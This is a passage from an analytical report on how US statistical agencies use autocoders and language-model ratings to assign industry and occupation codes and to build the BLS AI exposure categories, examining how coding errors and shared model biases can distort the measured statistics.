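By August 2023, 325,000 establishments had used BEACON to select a code, or 12.6 percent of all those that had selected one. If they made errors at the same rate as the businesses in the test, about 80,000 of them chose the wrong code, or about 3 percent of all establishments that selected one. The Bureau's later checks should catch some of these errors. But businesses that turn to BEACON because no listed activity fits may be harder to classify than the test businesses.

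### Whether BEACON's codes reach the BTOS

The Census Bureau draws the BTOS sample from its Business Register, a master list of American businesses. The sample it used until July 26, 2026 came from the 2023 version of the register, according to the survey's methodology.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Methodology*, which describes another product built on the Register, the Bureau first looks for an industry code in its Economic Census and other surveys. Only if those have none does it use codes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, records of new businesses, or tax returns. The National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018) adds that for many businesses, the Economic Census provides the Register's most complete update, or its only one.

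The dates are also consistent with this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2022 Economic Census Classification Mailing to be Sent Out* (2022) announced in October 2022 a mailing to roughly 500,000 small businesses to update their codes, with replies due by December 6. The main census followed in January 2023. An older Bureau page, *Economic Census (Classification)*, confirms that the Bureau uses such mailings to update the codes in the Register.

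BEACON's codes have therefore very likely reached the BTOS, but this is an inference. The survey's methodology doesn't mention BEACON, and the 2023 Register contains BEACON's codes only if the Bureau loaded the census results in time.

Any effect is probably small. The Register has more than 8 million establishments with employees, so the 325,000 that used BEACON make up about 4 percent, and those with wrong codes perhaps 1 percent. Many of the wrong codes will still be in the right sector, as when a full-service restaurant picks the code for a snack bar. The BTOS uses only the sector, the first two digits of the code, for sampling and weighting. It also publishes rates for three-digit subsectors, and wrong codes will distort those somewhat more.

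BLS supplies far more of the codes. The Census Bureau can match about 5.1 million single-location establishments to BLS records, and it takes the industry code from BLS for 2.4 million of them. The Census Bureau classifies a business mainly by what it sells, while BLS looks mainly at what its employees do, so BLS may classify an online retailer with a large warehouse as a warehouse. AI plays no part in that difference, but BLS is now testing an autocoder for industry codes, described below. Because BLS shares its codes with the Census Bureau every quarter, machine-suggested codes could also enter the BTOS this way.

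### How wrong sector codes blur adoption rates

A wrong sector code hardly affects the national adoption rate, because the business counts towards it either way, but it does distort the rates for individual sectors. In the example below, 5 percent of the firms in each of two sectors have the other sector's code.

| | Small sector | Large sector |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that belong to it | 100 | 1,000 |
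| True adoption rate of firms | 40% | 10% |
| Firms that carry its code | 145 | 955 |
| AI users among them | 43 | 97 |
| Measured adoption rate of firms | 29.7% | 10.2% |

The true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to under 20. Nearly all the damage is to the small sector, because the 50 strays from the large one make up a third of the firms carrying its code. If *c* is the share of firms with a given code that really belong to the other sector, then

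measured rate = (1 − *c*) × sector's true rate + *c* × other sector's true rate

so a low error rate overall can still mean a high *c* for a small sector. The information sector, which is small and uses AI heavily, is in roughly this position.

The harm from coding errors also depends on which sectors get mixed up. The U.S. Census Bureau says it has trouble separating information from professional services when a company both publishes software and advises on it. Both sectors use AI a lot, so mixing them up does little harm. The Bureau also has trouble separating shops from wholesalers, and online retailers from warehouses. The published sector rates leave out businesses that operate in more than one sector, which removes some of the hardest cases.

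The example assumes that the strays are typical of the sector they came from, but they may not be. The Bureau finds it hardest to classify businesses in fast-changing technologies and online intermediaries such as ride-sharing platforms, and those probably use more AI than other businesses in their sector. If half of the 50 strays from the large sector used AI, instead of a tenth, the measured rates would be 43.4 and 8.1 percent, and the gap would look wider than it is.

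### The American Community Survey's autocoder

The American Community Survey (ACS) asks people for the name of their employer, the kind of business it is, their main occupation and their most important duties. They answer in their own words, and the Census Bureau converts the answers into one of 271 industry codes and one of 570 occupation codes. Clerks reviewed every case until 2012.

*From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that the Bureau introduced that year. It looked for words and phrases in a dictionary built from the clerks' past decisions, and used logistic regression to give each possible code a probability. If the probability for either the industry or the occupation code was below 88 percent, both went to a clerk, which happened in about 70 percent of cases.

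The Bureau tried two replacements. One was a search engine that converted each answer and each official job title into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then chose the title whose numbers were closest to the answer's. *Improving the American Community Survey's Industry and Occupation Autocoding Process* (Zakrzeski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a version on 10,449 past responses. The search engine found the best code for both industry and occupation in 51 percent of them, compared with 29 percent for the old software. Clerks could add a new job title without retraining the system.

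The Bureau chose the other design, which learns from answers that clerks have already coded. The Bureau fine-tuned Llama, a language model that Meta makes freely available, by training it further on people's answers from 2024 and the codes that clerks gave them. It used a technique called LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original model unchanged.

Llama normally produces text, but in the autocoder its internal representation of a person's answers goes to two output layers. One scores every industry code and the other scores every occupation code, so the model can't make up a code. Both layers use all the answers, so an employer called "Hospital" makes a healthcare job more likely, and "registered nurse" makes a healthcare employer more likely. This helps the model code typical workers, but it could make the model less accurate for unusual ones, such as a software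 developer at a hospital.

The Bureau accepts a code if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.82. It chose that threshold because the resulting error rate is about 6 percent, the most that it allows its clerks. Before it started using the model in late 2025, the Bureau trained the model further on selected cases from 2023 and on cases that had caused problems.

| Share of cases coded without a clerk | Old software | Language model |
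|---|---|---|
| Industry | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation | 43% | 68% |
| Both | 28% | 52% |

The last row matters most for cost because a clerk still has to look at a case if either code is missing. Clerks now receive about a third fewer cases, but each computing run takes around six hours instead of 20 minutes.

The 6 percent error rate is an average over the cases the model keeps. If the model's probabilities are accurate, it is almost never wrong about a dentist, but a code that barely passes the threshold has nearly an 18 percent chance of being wrong. The errors will therefore be concentrated in jobs that people describe vaguely or that resemble several occupations. And if the Bureau judged the model against clerks' codes, any mistake the model had learned from the clerks would have counted as correct.

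*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that other occupation coding tools, built for various languages and classifications, get between 46 and 79 percent of codes right at the most detailed level. These rates are much lower than the Census Bureau model's, but the comparison favors that model because it passes half of its cases to a clerk and the other tools don't. The prototype's 51 percent accuracy, measured on a whole test file, better indicates how hard the task is, although it required two correct codes instead of one.

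### A series break while AI is spreading

Studies of AI and jobs often compare employment in occupations that AI could affect a lot with employment in those it could affect little. These comparisons depend on measuring how each occupation's size has changed, and a new autocoder can change the measured size even when actual employment stays the same.

Suppose an occupation truly employs 3 percent of workers both before and after the switch from an old coder to a new one. The old coder misses 10 percent of the occupation's workers and wrongly adds 0.05 percent of all other workers. The new coder misses 6 percent of the occupation's workers and wrongly adds 0.1 percent of all others.

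| Per million workers | Old coder | New coder |
|---|---|---|
| Members coded correctly | 27,000 of 30,000 | 28,200 of 30,000 |
| Others wrongly added | 485 of 970,000 | 970 of 970,000 |
| Measured share | 2.75% | 2.92% |

The occupation seems to have grown by 6 percent. If its true share had instead fallen by 6 percent over the same period, to 2.82 percent, the new coder would have measured it at 2.75 percent. The figures would show no change, so a researcher looking for job losses would find none.

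The same error rates would distort the figures for smaller occupations more. An occupation that truly employs 0.1 percent of workers would appear to grow from 0.14 to 0.19 percent, a rise of 39 percent, and about half of the people the new coder assigned to it would belong elsewhere. These error rates are invented, because an overall rate of 6 percent doesn't reveal the rates for single occupations. A researcher would need those rates to correct the figures.

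The ACS has already had a break of this kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* warns against comparing the 2024 figure for one occupation with earlier years. A planned change in coding procedures had put many answers into a catch-all group, "Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other", instead of several separate occupations. Office work is an obvious place to look for effects of AI, so someone who missed the warning could see particular office jobs shrink while the catch-all group grew, and conclude that AI was breaking up traditional clerical roles.

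The Bureau trained its language model mainly on clerks' codes from that year. If the clerks were following the new procedures, the model has probably learned to use the catch-all group as often as they did. The 2025 figures would then look consistent with those for 2024, but neither year would be comparable with 2023.

The switch to the language model may also affect young and old workers differently. The old software used demographic information as well as people's answers, according to Zakrzeski and colleagues, but the new model uses only the answers. If the old software relied partly on age to decide between, say, an assistant and a manager, dropping age would move some young workers into different occupations even if they described their jobs in the same words. Such a break would be a particular problem for research on AI and employment, which pays close attention to young workers.

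Beckhusen and colleagues compare how the two autocoders distribute workers across about 25 broad occupation groups. That is a sensible check, but it can't detect a shift from one office job to another within the same group.

The 2025 estimates will be the first to show any effect. If the Bureau used the new model only for answers processed late in the year, those estimates will mix the old and new methods, and the rest of the break will appear in the 2026 estimates. The Bureau has delayed its latest annual estimates indefinitely. The Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data* (2026) describes a protest letter of September 3, 2026 from a coalition of more than 100 groups.

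The delay at least gives the Bureau time to measure the break before publication. It could run the old software on the 2025 answers in minutes, but that alone wouldn't reproduce the old method, in which clerks coded most cases. Clerks would also need to code a random sample of the answers that the new model codes but the old software would have passed to them.

### New kinds of work

Beckhusen and colleagues list three weaknesses of the design the Bureau chose: it needs a lot of well-coded training data, can struggle with new industries and occupations, and can take a long time to update. The search engine the Bureau rejected was better in all three respects.

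Part of the difficulty is that the official list of occupations changes only at long intervals. If a job has no code of its own, both clerks and software have to put it under the nearest existing one, so neither can count prompt engineers separately if the list doesn't include them.

When a suitable code exists, accurate coding depends heavily on whether the model assigns low probabilities to the answers it is likely to miscode. An unfamiliar job title that gets a low probability goes to a clerk, as it should. Familiar words with a new meaning are more likely to cause errors. A person who writes "I manage agents" might represent actors or supervise software, and a model's training data from 2024 will contain many more examples of the first. If the model assigns a high probability to the wrong code for people who supervise software, the estimated number of people working with AI will be too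 low, and the error will grow as the job becomes more common.

Autocoders tend to be less accurate on data unlike their training data. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that the 46 to 79 percent accuracy applies only to test cases from the same source as the training data, and that accuracy is much lower on other data sets, where people use different terms and write longer or shorter descriptions. The ACS should avoid the largest drops in accuracy because it asks the same questions every year, but the words people use for their work still change.

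In price statistics, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites a study by Montbroussous and Monziols (2024), who tested software that sorts products into COICOP, the international classification of household spending. The software was 97.4 percent accurate on products that already had labels, but on new data from discount stores it correctly coded products accounting for only 41.4 percent of spending. Part of the gap may come from measuring the second result by spending, since a few miscoded big sellers would weigh heavily. Product names on till receipts are also much shorter than most job descriptions. Even so, the test on already labelled products was a very poor guide to performance on new ones, and the Census Bureau's 6 percent also comes from testing before the model went into use.

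### Training on the cases that software leaves behind

Clerks see only the cases that the software can't code confidently, and the Bureau trains new models on the clerks' codes. The 2024 training data therefore left out more than a quarter of the cases, which the old software had already coded. A successor trained the same way would learn from only the 48 percent of cases that the current model leaves to clerks.

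Hard cases are useful for training, but a model trained on few ordinary cases may give them inaccurate confidence scores, so a threshold of 0.82 may no longer give an error rate of 6 percent.

Mistakes that the model makes with high confidence are harder to correct. Suppose 1,000 people write that they manage AI agents. If the model codes 700 of them as talent agents and leaves the other 300 to clerks, training the next version on the clerks' codes will probably correct the mistake. If the model codes all 1,000 as talent agents with high confidence, no clerk sees them, so the next version gets no new training data about the job and the mistake can continue for years while the job grows.

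The Bureau could fill the gap by adding the software's own codes to the training data, but that would preserve errors even more directly. It has done this on a small scale with BEACON, where about 98,000 training entries come from descriptions that software had coded in the 2017 census. Whitehead and Dumbacher say the advantage of including these entries is consistency with those codes.

BEACON's suggestions could also introduce errors into its own training data. These data already include Economic Census answers up to 2022, and the Bureau plans to update the tool for 2027. When the right code is missing from BEACON's list, a respondent may choose a plausible wrong one. If that choice enters the training data, the next version will be more likely to suggest the same wrong code to similar businesses.

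*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* cites Schierholz and Schonlau (2021), who compared seven algorithms for coding occupations on five data sets. They concluded that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data and the quality of the original coding.

The remedy is to have clerks recode a random sample of the cases that the software coded by itself, without seeing its codes. The model codes more than a million ACS cases a year. A sample of 1 percent, or about 10,000 cases, would take a fiftieth of the clerical work that the Bureau has saved, and would measure an error rate of 6 percent to within about half a percentage point. It would be much less precise for rare occupations, since one with one worker in a thousand would appear only about ten times, so the Bureau would have to sample those more heavily. Adding the recoded cases to the training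 data would also help correct the next model on some of the cases that the current one miscoded with high confidence.

It isn't clear that the Bureau checks a random sample of machine-coded cases. Zakrzeski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would set up a quality control process. Beckhusen and colleagues say that the autocoder needs continuous checks to catch systematic errors early, but they don't describe such a sample. They promise a paper on how the Bureau built the model and how to retrain it. The size of any such sample and how clerks select it would be among the most useful details it could include.

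### Autocoders and payroll data at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

BLS collects job titles and descriptions from employers through its Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey and assigns SOC codes to them. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists an autocoder for this survey as in use. A second autocoder, still a pilot, recommends NAICS codes for businesses that have none in the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which draws on the records of state unemployment insurance programmes. The inventory gives no accuracy figures for either autocoder.

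Like BEACON, both tools recommend codes and leave the decision to a person, but their users are trained coders instead of business owners. That should reduce errors, but it also makes them harder to measure, because a busy coder may accept a plausible suggestion without much thought. High agreement between coders and the software could mean that the software is accurate or that the coders trust it too much. Only coders who haven't seen the suggestions can provide an independent check.

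In principle, economists could use the OEWS to check for a break in the ACS, since the two surveys use different software and respondents. If an occupation's count jumped in the ACS but not in the OEWS when the Census Bureau changed its autocoder, the software would be the likely cause. This works only if BLS doesn't change its own autocoder at about the same time.

The OEWS is also slow. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* points out that BLS publishes its figures by occupation only once a year, and that the monthly employer survey and the QCEW miss changes in particular types of work. Payroll records are more frequent and, if they had reliable occupation codes, could show the same worker moving between jobs.

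Michael Dalton's project at BLS aims to fill that gap by imputing the occupations. The National Academies' programme gives only the title of his poster, so it is unclear whether the imputation uses AI. A common approach is to take workers whose occupations are known, learn how occupation relates to pay, hours and industry, and then predict the occupations of everyone else.

Transitions are much harder to measure than totals, because an error in either period can create a false move. If 20 of 1,000 workers change occupation in a year and 6 percent of each year's codes are wrong, about 114 of the other 980 workers will have at least one wrong code, and nearly all of those 114 will seem to have changed occupation. The measured rate of change would be about 13 percent instead of 2 percent.

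That calculation assumes the errors in the two years are independent. Software that gets the same information about a worker each year will usually repeat any mistake, which creates no false move. But changing the software between the two years could create many false moves at once.

Errors could also depend on AI's effects. A model that identifies translators partly by their pay may misclassify them if AI drives their pay down. The data would then show translators moving into other occupations when they were doing the same work for less money. To rule this out, BLS would need to compare imputed occupations with real job titles for some of the same workers, before and after their pay fell.

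## The Bureau of Labor Statistics' AI exposure categories

Researchers who study AI's impact on jobs need to know which occupations it could affect. On August 27, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics released *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* with its 2025–35 employment projections, sorting 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Exposure means how far AI could do or assist an occupation's work, or how far people have been observed using it for such work. Lawyers, translators and journalists are in the very high category, and cleaners and firefighters are in the low one, according to Infobae's *La IA no afecta por igual a todos los trabajos* (2026).

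BLS built this table entirely from five existing data sets. In four of them, language models did some or all of the rating.

### The five sources and their raters

Three of the sources are theoretical ratings of what AI could do. One is a 2021 data set by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The others are the scores in two 2023 papers: *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI and two other institutions, and *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang. The remaining two sources are based on records of what people used AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used conversations with its model Claude, and Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues used conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in *Working with AI* (2025).

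| Source | What it measures | Who or what did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether ten uses of AI relate to the abilities a job needs | People recruited through an online marketplace |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could halve the time a task takes | Experts on language models, and GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Use of Claude, matched to job tasks | Claude |
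| Tomlinson and colleagues | Use of Copilot, matched to work activities | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 |

All five describe occupations with O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks, abilities and activities that make up each one. Eloundou and colleagues took its 19,265 tasks and gave each a label. A task gets E1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. It gets E2 if that would need extra software built on the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. (A fourth label, E3, covers tasks that need image tools, and the researchers merge it with E2.)

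An E1 task counts as 1 and an E0 task as 0, but there is no obvious value for E2. Eloundou and colleagues published three versions, in which an E2 task counts as 0, a half or 1. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the GPT-4 scores and found that the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 rises from 5.5 million when E2 tasks count as 0 to 36.2 million when they count as a half and 74.1 million when they count as 1.

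### From five scores to one category

BLS first converts every score to a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a lower score in the same source. This puts all five sources on a scale from 0 to 1. It also keeps only the order of the scores, so if a source rates every occupation too high by the same amount, the ranks don't change. Occupations with equal scores get the same rank. If a fifth of occupations had no recorded Claude use, for instance, all of them would rank 0 and the next one up would rank 0.2, however little use it had.

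BLS ranks occupations on six measures from Eloundou and colleagues, the three versions with human labels and the three with GPT-4 labels, and takes each occupation's median rank. It then takes the median of the occupation's three theoretical ranks and, separately, the median of its two observed ranks. The example below follows a made-up occupation with invented ranks through these steps.

| Step | Ranks | Result |
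|---|---|---|
| Eloundou, human labels | 0.62, 0.70, 0.74 | |
| Eloundou, GPT-4 labels | 0.66, 0.78, 0.82 | |
| Median of those six | | 0.72 |
| Theoretical median | Felten 0.55, Eloundou 0.72, Eisfeldt 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Observed median | Anthropic 0.40, Microsoft 0.70 | 0.55 |

Two numbers, 0.72 and 0.55, now represent the occupation. A clustering algorithm sorts it and the other 830 occupations into four categories by grouping those with similar numbers. This occupation would probably be "high", but that depends on the other occupations' numbers.

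Infobae counts 213 occupations in the low category and 206 in each of the other three. Clustering rarely produces such even groups, so the procedure probably sets the group sizes in advance. If so, about a quarter of occupations will always be rated as having "very high" exposure, whether AI can do a tenth of their work or nearly all of it.

Some sources don't cover every occupation. BLS needed 4,155 ranks (831 occupations times five sources), and 211 of them, or 5 percent, were missing. It imputed each missing rank from the occupation's other ranks and its broad occupational group. The missing ranks were concentrated in 75 occupations, which lacked almost three of their five ranks on average. Imputation adds no evidence about these occupations, so their categories depend heavily on the few sources that did cover them and on what similar jobs are like.

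### Why five sources are fewer than five opinions

Taking the median of three sources protects against an error in one of them. Suppose an occupation's true rank is 0.50. If one theoretical source puts it at 0.80 and the other two are right, the median is still 0.50. If two sources put it at 0.80 and the third is right, the median is 0.80, which is further from the truth than the simple average of 0.70.

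Two of the three theoretical sources are likely to share errors. Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same labels to the same 19,265 tasks as Eloundou and colleagues, using the same test of whether the time a task takes could be halved. If that test suits some kind of work badly, both scores will be off in the same direction. The theoretical rank is a median of three numbers, one from each source, so it can never fall outside the range set by these two. The Felten data set, the only one of the five that used no language model, can only affect where in that range the rank falls.

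The median of three sources gives less protection against error when two of them share mistakes. Suppose each source has a 20 percent chance of ranking an occupation far too high. If the mistakes are independent, at least two sources make one, and so push the median too high, about 10 percent of the time. If two sources always make the same mistake, the median is wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as a single source. The real figure must lie between these, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 don't make identical mistakes and half of the Eloundou measures use human labels.

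The observed ranks might seem to offer a check on the theoretical ones, but Anthropic's measure reuses the Eloundou ratings. As Mouchel and colleagues set it out, a task's score is

task score = *u* × *f* × *a*

where *u* is 1 if the records contain at least 100 uses of Claude for the task and 0 otherwise, *f* is 1 if the task's Eloundou score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and *a* runs from 0.5 to 1, rising with the share of uses in which people hand the task over to Claude instead of working on it together. A task labelled E0 in 2023 therefore scores zero no matter how much people use Claude for it. About 45 percent of tasks have that label.

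People probably do use AI for some of those tasks. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models relabel the tasks, and with the models' scores weighted equally, 12 percent of the tasks with recorded Claude use were labeled E0. Most of these involved some drafting or paperwork in a job that was mainly about other work. AI can be useful for a task without halving the time it takes, so a filter based on halving will exclude some real use.

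In the made-up occupation, suppose that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the human experts all wrongly gave E0 to many of the tasks. The Eloundou rank falls from 0.72 to 0.45 and the Eisfeldt rank from 0.80 to 0.50, so the theoretical median drops to 0.50. The filter cuts Anthropic's rank from 0.40 to 0.10, which lowers the observed median from 0.55 to 0.40. With only two observed sources, the median is their average, so the wrong one still pulls it down. The same mistake lowers both coordinates, which would make theory and evidence appear to agree.

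Because of this dependence, a task wrongly labelled E0 lowers both ranks. A task wrongly labelled as exposed has less effect on Anthropic's measure, because it still needs 100 recorded uses to count. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a paper on working conditions and AI exposure, concludes that a hybrid score of this type can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

Microsoft's measure is the more independent of the two because it doesn't use the Eloundou ratings. Tomlinson and colleagues count a work activity if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use, then adjust for how often Copilot completed the request and how much of the activity it could handle. Across workers, their scores correlate with the Eloundou ratings at 0.73. Some of that correlation must reflect real differences between jobs, since chatbots clearly help more with editing than with roofing. But both measures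 used OpenAI models for their labels and O\*NET for their job descriptions, so shared errors could also have raised the correlation.

More raters would not settle the matter. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, break down a model's rating of a task like this:

rating = true exposure + bias shared by all models + this model's own bias + random error

Averaging over several runs shrinks the last term, and averaging over several models shrinks the last two. Neither removes the shared bias, and comparing the models can't reveal it, because it is indistinguishable from true exposure in their ratings. This bias plausibly comes from the models' training text, which includes years of articles and papers about which jobs AI threatens, so their ratings may partly repeat common opinion.

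### How closely GPT-4 and people agreed in 2023

The human labels come from a narrow group. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the clearly physical activities themselves and gave the rest to people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. The researchers acknowledge that these raters knew language models better than they knew most occupations. The raters also mostly labelled general activities without seeing the occupation, even though an activity such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier handing over money and an online merchant emailing a receipt.

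The researchers compared the labels with GPT-4's in three ways.

| How E2 tasks count | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| Half | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| In full | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The 80.8 percent agreement in the first row is only about six percentage points above chance. People and GPT-4 each marked about one task in seven as directly exposed, and two raters picking tasks at random at that rate would agree 75 percent of the time, mostly on tasks that neither picked. The published figures imply that people marked only about a third of the tasks that GPT-4 marked.

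GPT-4 also agrees with the human labels partly because the researchers adjusted its prompt to match a set of them. When they gave GPT-4 a second version of the rubric for the same tasks, 76.0 percent of its labels matched those from the first version. Changing the instructions therefore altered almost a quarter of the labels.

People and GPT-4 agreed more closely on whole occupations than on single tasks, because mistakes on single tasks partly cancel out. With E2 tasks at half weight, people gave the average occupation a score of 0.30, and GPT-4 gave it 0.34. GPT-4 rated well-paid occupations slightly higher than people did.

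### What a different model or prompt does to the scores

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models apply the same rubric to the same tasks. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and the models agreed on as few as 57 percent of labels. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that the averages ranged from 14 to 51 percent of a job's tasks, and the share of occupations at high risk from 3 to 51 percent. It also reports that Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

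These differences affect research on jobs. Yin and colleagues compared how outcomes changed in more and less exposed occupations. The estimated effect on individuals varied 2.4-fold depending on which model rated exposure, and the estimate for counties ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant.

BLS uses only the ranks of exposure scores, so their levels matter little to it. The evidence on whether models agree on ranks is more mixed. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings barely correlate. Henseke and colleagues asked nine models to rate 1,100 combinations of task and occupation for British jobs and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. The levels differed much more, with the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranging from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored a different kind of exposure and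 found that three models ranked occupations very similarly but again differed on the levels.

The wording of the rubric may explain part of this. Henseke and colleagues asked each model to spread its probability over the four labels, whereas the original Eloundou rubric requires a single label. When they gave the original rubric to one of the models, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.57 with its probability-based ratings, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The choice of rubric therefore mattered more than the choice of model, and BLS relies on the original rubric for two of its three theoretical sources.

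Henseke and colleagues also measured how closely the ranking matches the original when one feature of the rating process changes. A value of 1 would mean the order stays the same.

| What changes | Consistency of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the random seed | 0.89 to 0.96 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Model version, same company | 0.75 (Google), 0.84 (OpenAI) |
| Company | 0.76 |

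Rerunning the same model can therefore make the ranking look more reliable than it is. Switching to a new version from the same company can change the ranking about as much as switching to a competitor's model. Prompts have been tested less. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) tried eleven prompts on 5,623 tasks from British job adverts, and the final version replaced time savings with the share of a task's content that AI could perform.

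Two ratings that correlate at 0.8 can still put many occupations in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 55 percent of occupations fall in the same quarter of both rankings, and most of the others move by one quarter. BLS's categories should be steadier because they combine several sources, though the gain is smaller than five sources would normally bring.

An individual occupation's score can also change a lot while the overall ranking barely changes. Mouchel and colleagues gave their seven models recent news, research and facts about working conditions, and weighted the models to fit records of Claude use. The resulting ranking of occupations correlates with GPT-4's at 0.91. But court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 on the exposure scale and general pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The new study changed the models, the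 rubric and the background material together, so these shifts can't be attributed to any one of those changes. They mostly average out for an economist comparing hundreds of occupations, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to train as a court reporter.

### The Bureau's own limits, and the case for publishing

BLS acknowledges most of these limits. It warns that labels from a language model depend on the model and the prompt, and that its own results depend on the choice of sources, the imputation and the grouping method. An exposure category is not a forecast of employment, wages, productivity, adoption or replacement, and it doesn't distinguish work that AI takes over from work that AI helps with. The sources also treat an occupation as a set of separate parts, so they miss cases where one task that AI can't do holds up the rest.

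The table is also out of date because its theoretical sources assume AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier. Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 rubric, by contrast, assumes a system that can plan, browse the web and work in office software. AI has improved more at some tasks than at others, so the table's ranking of occupations may no longer hold. In particular, most of the sources leave out images and video, so occupations that mainly involve working with pictures may rank too low.

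Yin and colleagues warn that running an old rubric through a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores. If BLS updated the scores this way, it would create a series break, which it could measure by publishing the old and new ratings for the same year.

Even so, BLS has good reason to publish the table. People choosing careers already look up these scores, often from a single company. In March 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic is tracking which jobs are most exposed to AI* listed the ten jobs that ranked highest on Anthropic's measure, with computer programmers at 75 percent and customer service representatives at 70. BLS combines that measure with four others and covers every detailed occupation for which it publishes projections. It also prints the limits beside the results, which helps because the Eloundou scores have spread much further than the warnings that came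 with them, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026).

Publishing the categories alongside the projections also makes it harder to mistake exposure for a decline in employment. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but BLS expects employment to fall by 5 percent for customer service representatives and grow by almost 4 percent for web developers. Lawyers are in the same category, and BLS expects their employment to grow by about 5 percent. State agencies want to use the table for monitoring. California EDD's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* describes plans to combine such measures with the state's employment data. Errors in occupation codes will also affect any such comparison.

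BLS could make the table more useful by reporting how many occupations change category when it leaves out each source in turn. Dropping the Eisfeldt scores would be especially informative, since it would give the Felten data set equal weight in the theoretical rank. BLS could also mark the 75 occupations with imputed ranks, because a careers adviser should treat those with more caution.

CBS News reports Anthropic's finding that BLS projects slower growth through 2034 for occupations more exposed to AI. This comparison can't confirm that exposure predicts job losses, because the same ratings helped shape both the exposure measure and the projections. According to BLS slides, its staff used the Felten scores, and later the Eloundou scores, to choose which occupations to examine for AI's effects before adjusting the projections. Anthropic's measure also includes the Eloundou ratings. The adjustments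 may account for little of the pattern, since they were conservative and allowed for rising demand in some jobs.

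## AI developers' usage records, sorted by their own models

Two of the five sources behind the BLS exposure table are based on records of what people asked Claude and Copilot to do. AI companies hold millions of these conversations, which are private and far too numerous for staff to read, so the companies have AI models label them. A model may label what the conversation was about, whether the person handed the task over to the AI, and whether the AI succeeded. Official tables and employment research now use the resulting percentages.

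### From a private conversation to a percentage

Anthropic launched its Economic Index in February 2025. The paper behind it, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), covers more than four million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Deep Ganguli of Anthropic describes a sample of around a million conversations over seven days, which his team filtered to those about work.

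Anthropic processes the sample with a tool called Clio, which has Claude summarize and sort conversations so that staff see groups and totals instead of transcripts. Each conversation must then be matched to one of the thousands of tasks in O\*NET. According to Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, Clio converts the conversation and the task descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then picks the nearest task. O\*NET lists which occupations perform each task, so task counts can be converted into shares for occupations.

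Claude also labels each use as automation, in which the user hands over the task with little or no further input, or augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. Handa and colleagues classed 57 percent of use as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Software development and writing made up nearly half of all use, and about 36 percent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks.

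Automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic counts a "feedback loop" as automation, as when someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Yet Handa and colleagues give iterating on an output as an example of augmentation. If a new model reclassified one in eight augmentation conversations as automation, the split would go from 57% augmentation and 43% automation to about even.

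In January 2026, Anthropic added measures that it gets by asking Claude set questions about anonymized transcripts. They cover the complexity of the task, the skills of the user and of the AI, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. Claude also estimates the time saved, which the next section covers.

Until June 2026 each report used a seven-day sample, so its results depended on which week was chosen. The company now samples continuously. It found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May, so a sample from the week of April 14 would have greatly overstated tax work.

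### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure uses these records to score each occupation. The score is an average of the task scores described in the previous section, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. In the task scores, augmentation counts half as much as automation.

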